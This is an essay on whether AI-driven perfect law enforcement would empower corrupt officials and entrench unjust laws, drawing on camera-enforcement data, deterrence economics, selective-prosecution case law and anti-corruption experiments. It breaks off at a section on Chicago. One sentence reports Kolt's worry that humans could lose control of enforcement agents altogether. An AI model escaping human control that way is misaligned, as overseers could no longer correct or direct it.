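# Would perfect law enforcement by AI entrench corrupt officials and make unjust laws harder to resist?

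## What is perfect law enforcement, and why might it be dangerous?

Perfect law enforcement means that the authorities detect and punish every breach of a law, or nearly every one. No state has ever had it for most offences, because finding offenders takes officers, time and money. There has therefore always been a gap between what the law forbids and what officials punish. Software can now do much of the watching and sorting, and the gap has begun to close for some offences. Some legal scholars and writers on AI policy fear that closing it would strengthen whoever controls the system, including corrupt officials, and make unjust laws harder to resist. Others expect closing it to lead to fewer victims and fairer policing.

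Machines can already handle speeding offences almost from start to finish. In California a speeding ticket used to require an officer, who could also let the driver off with a warning. According to SlashGear's *Radar Cameras In This State Can Now Give You A Ticket*, two recent state laws, one in effect from 2026, authorise pilot programmes in which radar and lasers measure speed and a camera photographs any vehicle over the limit. Penney and Schneier (2023) explain in *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement* that such systems use the number plate to send a citation to the car's owner, who counts as guilty unless he or she names another driver. In Luxembourg, according to Guichet.lu's *You were caught by an automatic speed camera*, the tax authority can collect an unpaid fine from the owner's bank or seize assets and income, and anyone disputing the fine must pay it first.

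### Four steps from breach to penalty

To enforce a law, someone has to detect a breach, identify the person responsible, decide whether to penalise them, and carry out the punishment. In automated enforcement, machines do some or all of these steps. Discretion is an official's freedom to decide whether, how and against whom to apply a law. Officials exercise it mainly when deciding whether to penalise someone, though a patrol officer who chooses to ignore a breach exercises it earlier.

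AI has changed detection most. In the Australian state of New South Wales, seatbelt fines rose by 2,357 per cent in a year, to 132,755 in 2024-25, according to figures from the motoring organisation NRMA in Xinhua's *Seatbelt fines issued in Australian state surge by over 2,000 pct* (2026). That implies about 5,400 fines the year before. Most of the rise came from newly introduced detection cameras, which accounted for 126,728 of the fines. Of those, 88 per cent were for belts worn wrongly rather than left off, a breach that a passing officer would probably miss or ignore. *Two weeks, 19,000 road offences* (Musa, 2026) reports that camera trailers in two cities in England's West Midlands picked out some 19,000 potential seatbelt and phone offences during a two-week trial in March 2026. The mayor said the numbers were far higher than the organisers had expected.

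A camera can see all of these through a windscreen. *Superintelligence and Law*, by the law professor Kolt (2026), is the fullest recent statement of the worry. Kolt expects AI agents (systems that pursue goals with little supervision) to search records for signs of benefit fraud and tax evasion too.

Cars are easy to identify by their plates, but a plate identifies the vehicle, not the person at fault. AAP's *AI camera traffic fines withdrawn after drivers appeal* reports that Western Australia has fined drivers for their passengers' seatbelt violations, and that its road safety minister has admitted some sympathy for those drivers. Face recognition and purchased data can identify people on foot or online. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, says American federal agencies can legally buy bulk datasets and use them to link an anonymous social media account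 to a name, sometimes because its owner once used it to log in to a delivery service. His scenario of a government doing this to a whole protest movement is hypothetical, but he argues that all the techniques in it are already widely used.

Enforcement systems differ in how much of the decision to penalize they leave to people. In Western Australia, software reviews every safety-camera image and deletes those showing no suspected offence, and at least two human adjudicators look at the rest before the state issues a fine, according to the WA Government's *Safety cameras*. The Netherlands has for years issued fines for uninsured and untested vehicles without this human review. A computer periodically compares the vehicle register with insurance and inspection records, a mismatch establishes the breach, and a largely automated process issues the fine. Copyright holders go further on the internet,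 where, as Penney and Schneier note, bots both find suspected copies and send the notices demanding their removal.

Punishment by fine is mostly paperwork, which computers have done for decades, but the volume is new. Western Australia, a state of roughly three million people, issued more than 31,000 infringements in the first month of its new cameras, according to the WA Government's *More safety cameras to come as part of $80 million investment*. After twelve months it had fined 300,000 drivers, according to Cedar News' *AI traffic cameras fine 300,000 WA drivers in first year* (2026). At two adjudicators per fine, that means at least 600,000 human checks in a year, and a government could save money by cutting them. Imprisonment still takes guards, cells and courts.

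A higher volume of enforcement also produces more mistakes. A false positive is an innocent person or lawful act that a system flags as a breach. In October 2025 a British minister learned that a speed-camera fault had led to incorrect fines and prosecutions. The UK Government promised in a statement to Parliament to trace those affected as far back as 2019. *AI road safety cameras are fuelling a surge in driver fines* (2026) describes a Western Australian driver who received almost A$20,000 in fines despite holding a seatbelt exemption, even though human reviewers were in place.

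### Punishing a breach and making it impossible

Kolt defines perfect enforcement as a regime in which "even the most minor legal infractions are discovered and penalized". He takes the term from Jonathan Zittrain, an internet law scholar who used it more broadly. Zittrain (2008), in *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement*, wrote about devices, such as phones and video recorders, that their makers can alter remotely after selling them. He saw that a government could reach every owner at once by pressuring the maker, and he distinguished three ways of doing this.

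- Preemption means designing a product so that the unwanted act cannot easily happen. Microsoft's Zune music player let owners beam songs to each other, but a song sent this way would play only three times, or for three days.
- Specific injunction means changing a device already in someone's home. In 2006 a Texas court ordered the satellite company EchoStar to disable the recording function in all but 192,708 of the boxes that infringed a rival's patent. There were millions in living rooms, and EchoStar could have done it with one software update. The order was on hold pending appeal when Zittrain wrote.
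- Surveillance means using the device to report on its owner. The FBI had secretly ordered a carmaker to switch on the microphones of an in-car assistance system and so listen to the people inside.

Of these, only surveillance feeds the four steps described above. Preemption at its limit is perfect prevention, a design that makes a forbidden act impossible, so there is no breach to punish. Zittrain counts the speed bump as preemption, but a driver can still take one fast and damage the car. In *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, the legal philosopher Klaus Günther (2026) reserves the word for designs that remove the choice, such as a control module that holds the car to the limit and that the driver cannot override. The distinction matters in practice because someone fined under a bad law can contest the fine in court and tell a newspaper about it, while someone whose car will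 not exceed the limit has no case to bring, or at least a much more unusual one.

### The argument for danger

Kolt states two risks, one about who gains power and one about unjust laws. He names companies and authoritarian governments as the likely beneficiaries; a corrupt official, one who uses public power for private or factional gain, need belong to neither. With that official added, the argument runs like this:

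1. Enforcement has always been partial, because human organisations can watch and process only so much.
2. AI lifts much of that limit, at least for breaches that leave a trace in images or data.
3. Every enforcement system has a controller, meaning a person or group able to set its rules, targets, thresholds and exemptions.
4. Some controllers are corrupt, and honest ones may have corrupt successors.
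5. Therefore corrupt officials gain power, since they can reach any opponent and spare any friend. (This follows from 1 to 4.)
6. Some laws are unjust: they wrong the people they bind, even where a legislature validly made them.
7. People have resisted such laws, and sometimes ended them, partly by breaking them and by organising before the authorities could stop them.
8. Enforcement that catches every breach, or prevents it, closes those routes.
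9. Therefore unjust laws become harder to resist and to repeal. (This follows from 1, 2 and 6 to 8.)

Perfect law enforcement could entrench corrupt officials without making unjust laws harder to resist, or the reverse. A corrupt minister could do great damage with a reasonable tax code, and an honest civil service could enforce an unjust law to the letter. Answering one concern therefore doesn't answer the other, which people in this debate tend to forget.

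Besides the effect on civil disobedience (open, principled law-breaking that aims to change a law or policy), Kolt notes that people who want to challenge an unjust law in court might incur a penalty before they could make their case. He also observes that a company could direct its agents to enforce some laws and ignore others as its business required, and that a government could use them to stifle dissent. He raises the possibility that humans lose control of the agents altogether, in which case no human, corrupt or not, would be directing them. Kolt presents all of this as reasoning about systems that do not exist yet.

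Mulligan (2008), in *Perfect Enforcement Of Law*, wrote about red-light cameras and the music industry's automated searches for illegal copies. Günther quotes her conclusion that perfect enforcement would make it harder for a society to gather momentum against unjust or unwise laws. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies this idea to history, suggesting that if past rulers had had perfect surveillance and automated enforcement, slavery might never have been abolished and women might never have won the vote, though this can't be tested. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, accept that breaking the law is sometimes morally desirable, but their subject is whether AI systems should obey the law.

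Zittrain's version depends on premise 4. He argued that technology spreads between countries, so a device built for easy enforcement in a country with independent courts will work just as well in one without them, and the losses there may outweigh the gains at home. He had in mind the repressive governments of his day and those that might arise "anywhere in the future".

### The case for enforcing nearly everything

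The position paper *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that most law-breaking is fraud, theft, bribery, intimidation and evasion, which shift burdens onto others, rather than protest against the law. Each such act has a victim, so a state that caught more of them would have fewer victims. Even critics of perfect enforcement see its appeal. Zittrain concedes that there would seem little reason not to wave a wand that made killing impossible, and that some people who break a law they believe in might be glad of a system that stopped them. Günther admits that it would be hard to argue in public against a chip that keeps a drunk driver from starting the car.

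It is harder to tell how much the new cameras prevent. Western Australia's government says they have saved lives and changed how people drive. Fines fell from more than 31,000 in the first month to an average of around 25,000 a month over the year, which may reflect a smaller change than the government's language implies, although the number of cameras may also have changed. Crash figures would be a better test.

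The other main attraction of perfect enforcement is equal treatment. Police officers choose whom to stop, and prejudice can affect that choice, whereas a camera at a junction photographs every car that runs the light. Zittrain allowed that this might be fairer, since drivers could no longer get special treatment because of their race, wealth or gender. Someone still decides which junctions get cameras, however. The position paper makes the same point about institutions, where the rule of law means applying rules predictably and impersonally, "without selective enforcement or arbitrary power". On this view, patchy enforcement is itself a source of corruption, because officials who may let people off can take bribes to do so.

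Zittrain also takes seriously the democratic objection that opponents of a bad law should get it amended or repealed rather than rely on the police being too busy to enforce it. He answers that this assumes the public can remove lawmakers and the government cannot direct judges, and in many countries neither is true.

The case for strict enforcement is therefore strong for laws against violence, fraud and dangerous driving, but much weaker for unjust laws, which the position paper sets aside as a separate problem.

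### Detecting everything and punishing everything

Much of the disagreement arises because "perfect enforcement" can mean either detecting every breach of the law or punishing every breach. Suppose that people in a town break laws 1,000 times in a month, and that the mayor and the mayor's friends commit ten of those breaches. Ordinary policing catches 50, through a mixture of luck, habit and complaints. If the town hall gets a system that detects all 1,000 but still punishes only 50, the mayor can choose which 50. If it punishes all 1,000, the mayor and friends are punished too.

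The first arrangement is total detection with selective enforcement, which means punishing some people and not others for the same breach. It gives officials more choice over whom to punish, and it is what most people who fear corrupt officials have in mind. Kolt's example of a company telling its agents not to enforce certain laws belongs here, although it falls outside his definition, under which every infraction meets a penalty. The second arrangement is total punishment, which seems to work against corrupt officials, because bribery and embezzlement are also crimes and a system that punished every breach would catch the officials who commit them.

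In practice, perfect enforcement might not catch corrupt officials, because a bribe usually doesn't show up in a photograph the way an unfastened seatbelt does, and whoever controls the system decides what it looks for. Punishing every violation also makes unjust laws worse for the people they wrong, because tolerant officers and overworked prosecutors no longer let some of them off. The same system could therefore reduce corruption and entrench bad laws.

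Automated enforcement provides the equal treatment its supporters promise only if every detected breach is punished, and existing programmes do not work that way. Before Western Australia began issuing fines, it ran its cameras for an eight-month warning period. They flagged more than 380,000 potential breaches, and the state sent 65,000 caution notices, according to the motoring site WhichCar. Some of the remaining 315,000 were presumably errors or repeat sightings of the same driver, and nothing suggests favouritism. Since the fines began, the state has also waived some for drivers caught several times in one day, AAP reports. This seems humane, but it is still discretion, which officials now exercise after the cameras have detected a breach.

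## How does detecting every breach let officials choose whom to punish?

Officials can choose whether to forgive or prosecute only the breaches they know about, so a system that detects every breach gives them that choice over everyone. Existing laws are poorly suited to such a system because legislatures wrote most of them, and set the penalties, when the authorities caught few offenders.

### What certainty does to a fine

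The standard economic account comes from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). Becker assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time on something else. Both the size of the punishment and the chance of receiving it deter them, and multiplying the two gives the expected penalty. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) gives the example of a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction, which deters roughly as much as a certain loss of $100.

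Becker then adds up what crime costs a society:

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO

Here O is the number of offences, D is the net harm they do, and C is the cost of catching and convicting people when the chance of conviction is p. The last term is the loss from punishment, where f is the harm a punishment does to the offender and b converts that into a loss to society. For a fine, b is about zero because the money only changes hands. For prison, b is more than one because society also pays for guards and buildings.

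A government can choose both the chance of conviction, p, and the fine, f. Raising the fine costs it almost nothing, whereas raising the chance of conviction takes more police officers, judges and juries. If offenders respond only to the expected penalty, the government therefore saves money by catching fewer people and fining them more. Becker mentions some limits on this, including that juries may refuse to convict when punishments are very high. Still, it helps explain why a fine can look large beside the offence, since the fine has to make up for all the times the offender wasn't caught.

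Suppose speeding carries a $200 fine and a driver has a 1 per cent chance of paying it each time. The expected penalty is $2 per breach. If cameras raise the chance to 100 per cent, the expected penalty rises to $200, even though no legislature voted to increase it. A driver who speeds 50 times a year could previously expect to pay $100 in fines, with about a 60 per cent chance of paying nothing. The same driving would now cost $10,000. Most people would slow down, but a driver who cut back to five times a year would still pay $1,000, ten times the previous expected total.

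Becker's theory implies that the legislature should respond by lowering the fine. He found that better police technology reduces the best level of punishment, and thought this might be why punishments had grown milder as policing improved. If catching people costs nothing and every offender pays, the fine should equal the harm done by one more offence. The new fine for speeding should therefore be $2 if the old system gave the right amount of deterrence, though the legislature may never have reasoned this way and might want less speeding than the old system produced. But the legislature has to vote to lower a fine, while a police department can often raise the chance of paying it by buying equipment.

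### Laws that depend on patchy enforcement

Enforcement is patchy partly because of cost and partly because, as Stigler noticed, the public sometimes doesn't want a law enforced. A community that sees no great wrong in drinking or ordinary speeding can leave the statute alone and keep the agency short of money, so that officers have time only for chronic drunkenness and extreme speeds. Juries can also acquit offenders. Stigler approved of this flexibility, because legislators can adjust a budget much more easily than rewrite a statute. Automated enforcement weakens control through the budget, because a cut does less to restrain an agency that needs little money or earns its own from fines.

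Van Doren, in *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, calls strict laws with limited enforcement "optimal hypocrisy". His favourite example is a highway in suburban Maryland with a limit of 55 miles per hour, where a driver who obeyed the sign would risk being hit from behind. Traffic law is also likely to be the first area where limited enforcement ends. *Ideal Enforcement* (Smith, Michael and Ehsani, 2024) uses traffic law as a case study of how automated and private enforcement could together dramatically increase the total amount of enforcement.

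Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, makes the same point about American law in general. In a March 2026 interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times, excerpted in New Savanna's *Government surveillance and AI (the Pentagon vs. Anthropic)* (2026), he said the US has a huge number of statutes, many of them extremely broad. He said the system works because "the government does not enforce those laws anything like uniformly", and that AI makes uniform enforcement possible. He recalled that one intelligence agency, though he had forgotten which, collected so much data in a year that it would need eight million analysts to process it.

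In his conversation with Mounk, *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Ball used his own family as an example. Paying an analyst to follow their movements would have cost far more than the information was worth. Software agents bring that cost close to zero without any change in the law.

Both examples are about reading data, though, and eight million artificial analysts would not give a government any more courtrooms. It could detect every breach long before it could prosecute them all. At least for breaches that need a trial, what Dean Ball calls uniform enforcement would probably be only uniform detection at first.

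*Falling Short in the Data Age* (2019), by the law professors Shu-Yi Oei and Diane Ring, is the closest study of what is lost when this happens. Oei and Ring examine the gap between what the law forbids and what the authorities punish in practice. They focus on the informal room people have to break a rule without consequences, and leave out leniency written into the statute itself, such as tax relief for a spouse who knew nothing of the other's fraud.

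Their example is someone who steals a pumpkin from a neighbour's porch. The thief may escape punishment because the authorities never find out, or because a police officer finds out but gives a lecture instead of making an arrest. Street cameras would prevent much of the escape that depends on going unnoticed, but their effect on police leniency is harder to predict. Police might find it awkward to ignore a theft when the public could see they knew about it. They might also keep ignoring petty thefts and concentrate on bigger crimes, or use the theft against somebody they suspected of something worse.

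Oei and Ring expect the room for error to shrink faster for less sophisticated people and for groups that the authorities target. They think more openness would reduce this difference but not remove it. They don't defend all of the old leniency, since who received it has often depended on race, money and political favour.

People who break a law can escape punishment because the authorities don't find out or because an official decides not to act. Escaping detection is a matter of luck, and a mayor's critics can be lucky as well as the mayor's friends. That luck was never perfectly impartial, since police patrol some streets more than others, but it didn't require an official's permission. Once every breach is on file, offenders go unpunished only if an official lets them.

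### A town where everyone is guilty

In a hypothetical town of 50,000 adults, each adult commits 20 minor breaches of the law a year. The town detects all one million breaches but has the staff and court time to pursue only 5,000. An official dislikes 200 people because they write to the newspaper or gave money to an opposing candidate, and has every one of them prosecuted for a breach they did commit. These people make up 0.4 per cent of the adults but 4 per cent of the cases.

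If the town had chosen its 5,000 cases at random, about 20 would have involved those critics instead of 200. A statistician with the full log of breaches and a list of the critics would see the difference at once, but outsiders are unlikely to have the log. The official could also make the bias harder to detect by prosecuting only the 20 most effective critics, which would take up 0.4 per cent of the caseload and might silence many of the others. Favours are even harder to spot. Fifty friends of the official would normally face about five cases a year between them, and nobody would notice five cases missing from 5,000.

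Officials don't need near-perfect detection to be able to choose whom to punish. Stigler gives the chance of catching someone at least once in n offences as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of catching any one of them. For a resident who commits 20 breaches a year, the result is 18 per cent if p is 1 per cent, 88 per cent if p is 10 per cent, and nearly 99 per cent if p is 20 per cent. The formula treats each breach as an independent draw, which isn't true of real policing. At the last of these rates, an official would have evidence against almost everybody, even though four in five breaches went undetected. Perfect enforcement may well be out of reach, as some people say, but that does little to reduce this risk.

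Storing records of breaches makes selective punishment worse. If the town may prosecute a breach up to two years after it happens, an ordinary resident's file holds 40 breaches on the day he or she first criticises the mayor.

Jackson (1940), in *The Federal Prosecutor*, gave the classic warning about this kind of power when, as US Attorney General, he addressed the country's chief federal prosecutors. He told them that ten times his department's staff could not have dealt with every probable federal crime, and that a police force that strictly enforced the traffic laws would arrest half of all drivers on any given morning. Prosecutors therefore have to choose their cases, which means they can choose their defendants. With so many crimes in the statute books, a prosecutor has a fair chance of finding at least a technical breach by almost anyone. Jackson feared prosecutors "picking the man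 and then searching the law books" for an offence.

In 1940 investigators had to do that search, and a prosecutor could pursue only as many enemies as they had time for. A database query takes seconds, and police officers have already misused licence-plate databases for their own purposes.

Total detection also makes Jackson's advice on choosing cases honestly less useful. He wanted prosecutors to select the most flagrant offences, those that did the most public harm and those with the surest proof. When cameras record every breach, the proof is strong in every case, and few of a million minor breaches stand out as flagrant or harmful. A dishonest official can then defend almost any selection, and even an honest one has less guidance in choosing.

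Jackson called a sense of fair play in prosecutors perhaps the best protection against abuse of their power. He may be right, but it can't protect anyone from a prosecutor who lacks it.

An official can also use a recorded breach without taking it to court. Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, argues that pervasive surveillance may give American police probable cause (reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed an offence) against almost everyone in an area, at least for offences like speeding and jaywalking. They could then arrest virtually anyone. An arrest allows them to search the person, the car and, to a more limited extent, the home, so someone arrested for jaywalking might end up facing a drugs charge.

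US Supreme Court rulings already give police some freedom to choose whom to stop and arrest for minor offences. In *Atwater v. City of Lago Vista* (2001), the Court upheld the arrest of a Texas mother for a seatbelt offence that carried only a fine. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), it held that if a driver has committed a traffic offence, an officer's real motive for stopping the car doesn't make the stop unreasonable. Many states require an officer to have witnessed a minor offence before making an arrest without a warrant, but with a clear recording, the police could presumably get a warrant.

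### An accusation from 2025

The best-known recent dispute of this kind didn't require AI. In April 2025 Bill Pulte, who headed the federal agency that regulates housing finance, referred Letitia James to the Justice Department over her mortgage papers. James, a Democrat, was New York's attorney general and had brought a civil fraud case against Donald Trump. Pulte made a similar referral about Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator and another prominent opponent of the president.

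Prosecutors charged James with bank fraud and making a false statement that October. She denied the charges, and her lawyers argued that the government had singled her out because of her work against Trump. The lead prosecutor answered that no one is above the law and that the facts were clear. In November a judge dismissed the case because the prosecutor's appointment was unlawful, without deciding whether the motive was political. In December two grand juries declined to re-indict James.

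The Jackson List's *The Federal Prosecutor in 1940 and in Hope Even Today* (2026) more broadly accuses the Justice Department's leaders of acting on political and personal animus. They have maintained that they are ending the political use of prosecution.

Whatever its motive in James's case, the government had to persuade a panel of citizens before it could bring a felony charge again, and it failed twice. Stigler wrote that the community can review a law through jury verdicts, but no jury reviews an automated fine before it is mailed.

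### Why it doesn't help that the charge is true

A critic whom the town prosecutes will usually have no defence, because the trial is about whether the breach happened and the cameras recorded it. The critic's complaint is that the town ignored the same breach by thousands of other people. More accurate cameras weaken the critic's defence further, because they produce fewer false positives to dispute. Much of the public argument about AI policing concerns errors, which do matter, but a system with no errors would serve a vindictive official very well.

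American courts recognise a defence of selective prosecution, which goes back to *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886). San Francisco required anyone running a laundry in a wooden building to get permission from its board of supervisors. The board refused some 200 Chinese applicants and approved all but one of the 80 or so others. The Supreme Court held that a law that is fair on its face is still unconstitutional if officials apply it this unequally.

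Few defendants since then have had figures like those. They must now show that a policy had a discriminatory effect and that officials intended it. To show the effect, they have to point to similar people whom the authorities left alone. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), black defendants facing crack cocaine charges in Los Angeles asked to see the government's files. They offered evidence that the defendant was black in all 24 such cases that the local public defender's office had closed in 1991. The Supreme Court said this was not enough, because the defendants had not identified people of other races whom the government could have prosecuted but didn't. Defendants therefore need some evidence of selectivity before they can obtain the documents most likely to prove it.

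*Wayte v. United States* (1985) is closer to the town example. Hundreds of thousands of young men had failed to register for a possible military draft. The government prosecuted only a handful, all of whom had announced their refusal or been reported by someone else, so most of those charged were vocal opponents of registration. David Wayte had written to officials, including the president, saying he would not register. The Court upheld the policy. Although the government knew the policy would lead to the prosecution of protesters, Wayte had not shown that it chose the policy for that reason. The Court also accepted that the government had no other effective way to find offenders at the time.

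A government that detected every breach could not make that last argument, because it would know about the silent offenders too. It would have to explain why it pursued only the vocal ones. Its log would contain the names of people who did the same thing and went free, which the defendants in *Armstrong* lacked. In the imaginary town, 995,000 breaches would go unpunished every year. In principle, total detection could make selective prosecution easier to prove.

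In practice this depends on who can see the log. Officials hold it, and under *Armstrong* a defendant would need some evidence before a court ordered them to hand it over. If the town published its enforcement records, a discriminatory effect might be easy to show. Discriminatory intent would still be hard to prove, because officials with a million breaches to choose from can nearly always find a neutral criterion that covers the people they want to punish. For example, the town might announce a campaign against illegal parking that doesn't mention politics and tickets only real violations, but run it on the streets around the opposition's offices.

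### What it would take to punish everyone

Supporters of strict enforcement could reply that the town can stop choosing whom to punish by fining every breach automatically. This already works in some areas. An automatic toll bills every vehicle that passes, and nobody thinks of it as a weapon against the opposition. But tolls are small and the rule is simple, so the same approach may not work for other laws.

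In the town, a $200 fine for each of a million breaches would come to $200 million a year, or $4,000 per adult. People would change their behaviour, but even if breaches fell by nine-tenths, the town would have to issue 100,000 fines a year, averaging $400 per adult. If two reviewers each spent a minute on every case, checking the images would take only about 3,300 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs. But if one person in ten disputed the fine, there would be 10,000 disputes, twice as many as the town can handle. Offences that carry prison would cost far more to handle, because each contested one needs a trial.

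Fines on this scale would also give officials another way to choose whom to punish. Many households could not pay and would have to ask for a waiver, a reduction or more time, and whoever decided those requests could be generous to friends and strict with critics. To avoid this, the town would have to cut its penalties before it switched the system on, because a council that enjoys the revenue may never get round to cutting them later. At $2 a breach, the average adult would owe $40 a year even without changing any habits, which is annoying but too little to give an official power over anyone.

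Exceptions are harder to handle. Some drivers speed because a passenger is bleeding, or cross a red light to let an ambulance through. Günther criticizes the hope that AI could perfect legal rules until they gave a single correct answer in every case. Without such rules, the town must either fine the driver with the bleeding passenger or let someone grant exemptions. Most people would want the exemptions, but whoever grants them can be lenient to one driver and not to another.

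The town could treat people equally without punishing everyone by drawing its 5,000 cases by lot, perhaps giving more tickets in the draw to offences that do more harm. This would fit Stigler's advice that agencies should pursue frequent and damaging offenders instead of collecting easy cases to improve their statistics. The town would need no extra courtrooms, and the 200 critics would face about 20 cases a year, the same as any other 200 people. But someone would have to be able to check both the draw and the log behind it, because an official could protect a friend by deleting their entries beforehand, even if the draw itself was fair.

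## Does automation reduce corruption or move it higher up?

An official who can let people off can charge them for it. If a driver facing a $200 fine pays the officer $50 to forget it, both of them gain. A speed camera records the offence without an officer there to bribe, and when a computer sends a pension straight to a bank account, no official handles the money and can keep a tenth of it. The hopeful view of automation is that it removes the meetings where people pay small bribes.

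### What happened when machines handled the money

The best evidence comes from India and concerns payments and attendance rather than policing. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) describes an experiment with the state of Andhra Pradesh, which introduced biometric payment cards in a random order across 157 subdistricts with 19 million people. Workers on a public employment scheme identified themselves by fingerprint and collected their wages from a local agent. Leakage, the gap between the pay shown in official records and the pay households reported receiving, fell by 12.7 percentage points, about 41 per cent of its level in the subdistricts still waiting for cards. Official spending barely changed, so money that used to go missing was reaching workers. Leakage fell this much even though only about half the payments in the treated areas had moved to the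 new system.

In Bihar, a reform changed how village councils drew money for the same scheme. Councils had previously asked higher officials for an advance. Under the reform, they entered each worker's name and wages in a central database and received the money electronically. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2020), in *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs*, compared places randomly chosen for the reform with places that did not have it. Spending fell by about 24 per cent, but households reported no less work and no lower wages. Fewer invented households appeared on the payroll, and local officials declared less personal wealth.

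These effects are large, but they depend on how officials were stealing. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar also studied food rations in the state of Jharkhand. Fingerprint checks at ration shops did not reduce leakage at first, and households that had not linked an identity number to their ration card lost about a tenth of their benefits. A fingerprint check can confirm that the right person came to the shop, but not how much grain the shopkeeper handed over.

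Two experiments from the same part of Rajasthan, both involving the charity Seva Mandir, show even more clearly that monitoring also needs someone to apply the penalties. In the first, teachers at the charity's village schools had a pupil photograph them at the start and end of each day with a camera whose date and time they couldn't alter, and their pay depended on the photographs. *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2012) reports that absence fell to 21 per cent, against 42 per cent in comparison schools. In the second, government nurses stamped a register with a time clock, and the health administration was supposed to dock the pay of those who stayed away. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) reports that attendance rose sharply at first, but the administration then granted the nurses more and more "exempt days", and within about a year and a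 half the scheme had no effect.

The clocks kept working, but the experiments differed in who could excuse an absence. The charity applied its own pay rule to the teachers, while the nurses' superiors could excuse the nurses' absences. None of these experiments tested whether cameras stop traffic police from taking bribes. That seems likely, but it is an inference.

### Software that watches officials

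Officials have more reason to undermine a system that looks for their own crimes than to undermine a time clock. China tried such a system, called Zero Trust, which the South China Morning Post described in February 2019. The Chinese Academy of Sciences had developed it with the Communist Party's disciplinary bodies. It could search more than 150 government databases for suspicious patterns, such as an unexplained transfer of property, and check satellite images to see whether a village road the state had paid for existed. According to the newspaper, it had flagged 8,721 officials for misconduct since 2012. Most kept their jobs after a warning or a light punishment, though some went to prison.

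Zero Trust covered only 30 counties and cities, about one per cent of the country's administrative area, and by 2019 several of them, including Mayang county in Hunan, had switched it off. A researcher on the project told the newspaper that local governments might not feel comfortable with the technology. There were also legitimate reasons for discomfort, because the software could identify suspects but gave poor explanations for flagging them, and disciplinary officers had to find the proof themselves. This account rests on one newspaper's interviews, but it fits the nurses' story, where people whom a system was meant to watch also had a say in whether it ran.

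Albania's experiment is more recent and far better publicized. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a "minister" and promised that it would clean up public tenders. Diella began as a chatbot that the national information agency built with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026). By Diella's first anniversary, the agency was under investigation for an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to EFE's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, which relays the findings of an international network of investigative reporters, says the inquiry also covers suspected cooperation with a criminal group. Rama has continued to defend Diella, telling the UN General Assembly on 25 September 2026 that his government had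 created it to make the state more accountable, as Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports.

Sula (2026) goes further in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calling Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. An investigation doesn't prove guilt, and the suspicion falls on people at the agency, not on the chatbot's decisions. A fair test of Diella would compare the number of bidders and the prices in Albanian tenders before and after its introduction. But the case does show why even software that works as designed is a weak guarantee against corruption, since the people who build a system to judge bids can have a stake in which bids win.

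### Someone has to write the rule

Turning a speeding law into code seems to require no judgment, because a car is either over the limit or it isn't. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, presented at a Stanford conference in April 2013. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). They received speed data from a commuter's car and the speed limits along its route, and had two weeks to write a program that would find violations and issue mock tickets. The researchers told one group to apply the letter of the law and another to apply its intent, and gave a third a written specification that a lawyer and a computer scientist had checked.

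Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability* describes 52 programmers who each worked alone on a program to issue speeding tickets for the same hour-long commute. The programs ranged from issuing no tickets to issuing one for every sensor reading above the limit. If the sensor took a reading every second and the car spent ten minutes over the limit, the driver could receive anywhere from no fines to 600, depending on the program.

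The speed limit alone doesn't determine how many offences a driver has committed. Each programmer had to decide whether a continuous stretch of speeding is one offence or hundreds, and whether to forgive a small excess. Hills made this harder, because the car drifted over the limit on slopes even with its cruise control set exactly at the limit. The written specification reduced the differences between the programmers' results but didn't eliminate them.

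The students had no legal training, and an agency would normally test its software before fining anyone, so a real programme is unlikely to be this erratic. But the agency removes the variation by having someone pick one answer, and that person then decides how strict the law is for every driver. After the experiment, the researchers asked the students whether they would want to drive under their own programs. All but one said no, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), and the other would agree if she could add a secret exemption for herself.

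A patrol officer can spare only the drivers he or she stops, but someone who can edit an automated enforcement system's exemption list can permanently spare any car in the city.

Whoever sets a system's thresholds has the same kind of reach. Red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015, *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*), and somebody chooses that figure. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) point out in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that any system that estimates risk needs a cut-off. Lowering it catches more real cases but also produces more false positives. Better software shifts this trade-off but does not remove it, so someone always has to choose which mistakes to accept. They add that local officials in China have reason to manipulate the numbers fed into such systems, because their careers depend on meeting stability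 targets, and that the companies selling the systems have reason to overstate their reliability.

Officials also decide which equipment to buy, from whom, and how much of it. In Chicago that decision was for sale.

### Chicago: the contract for the cameras

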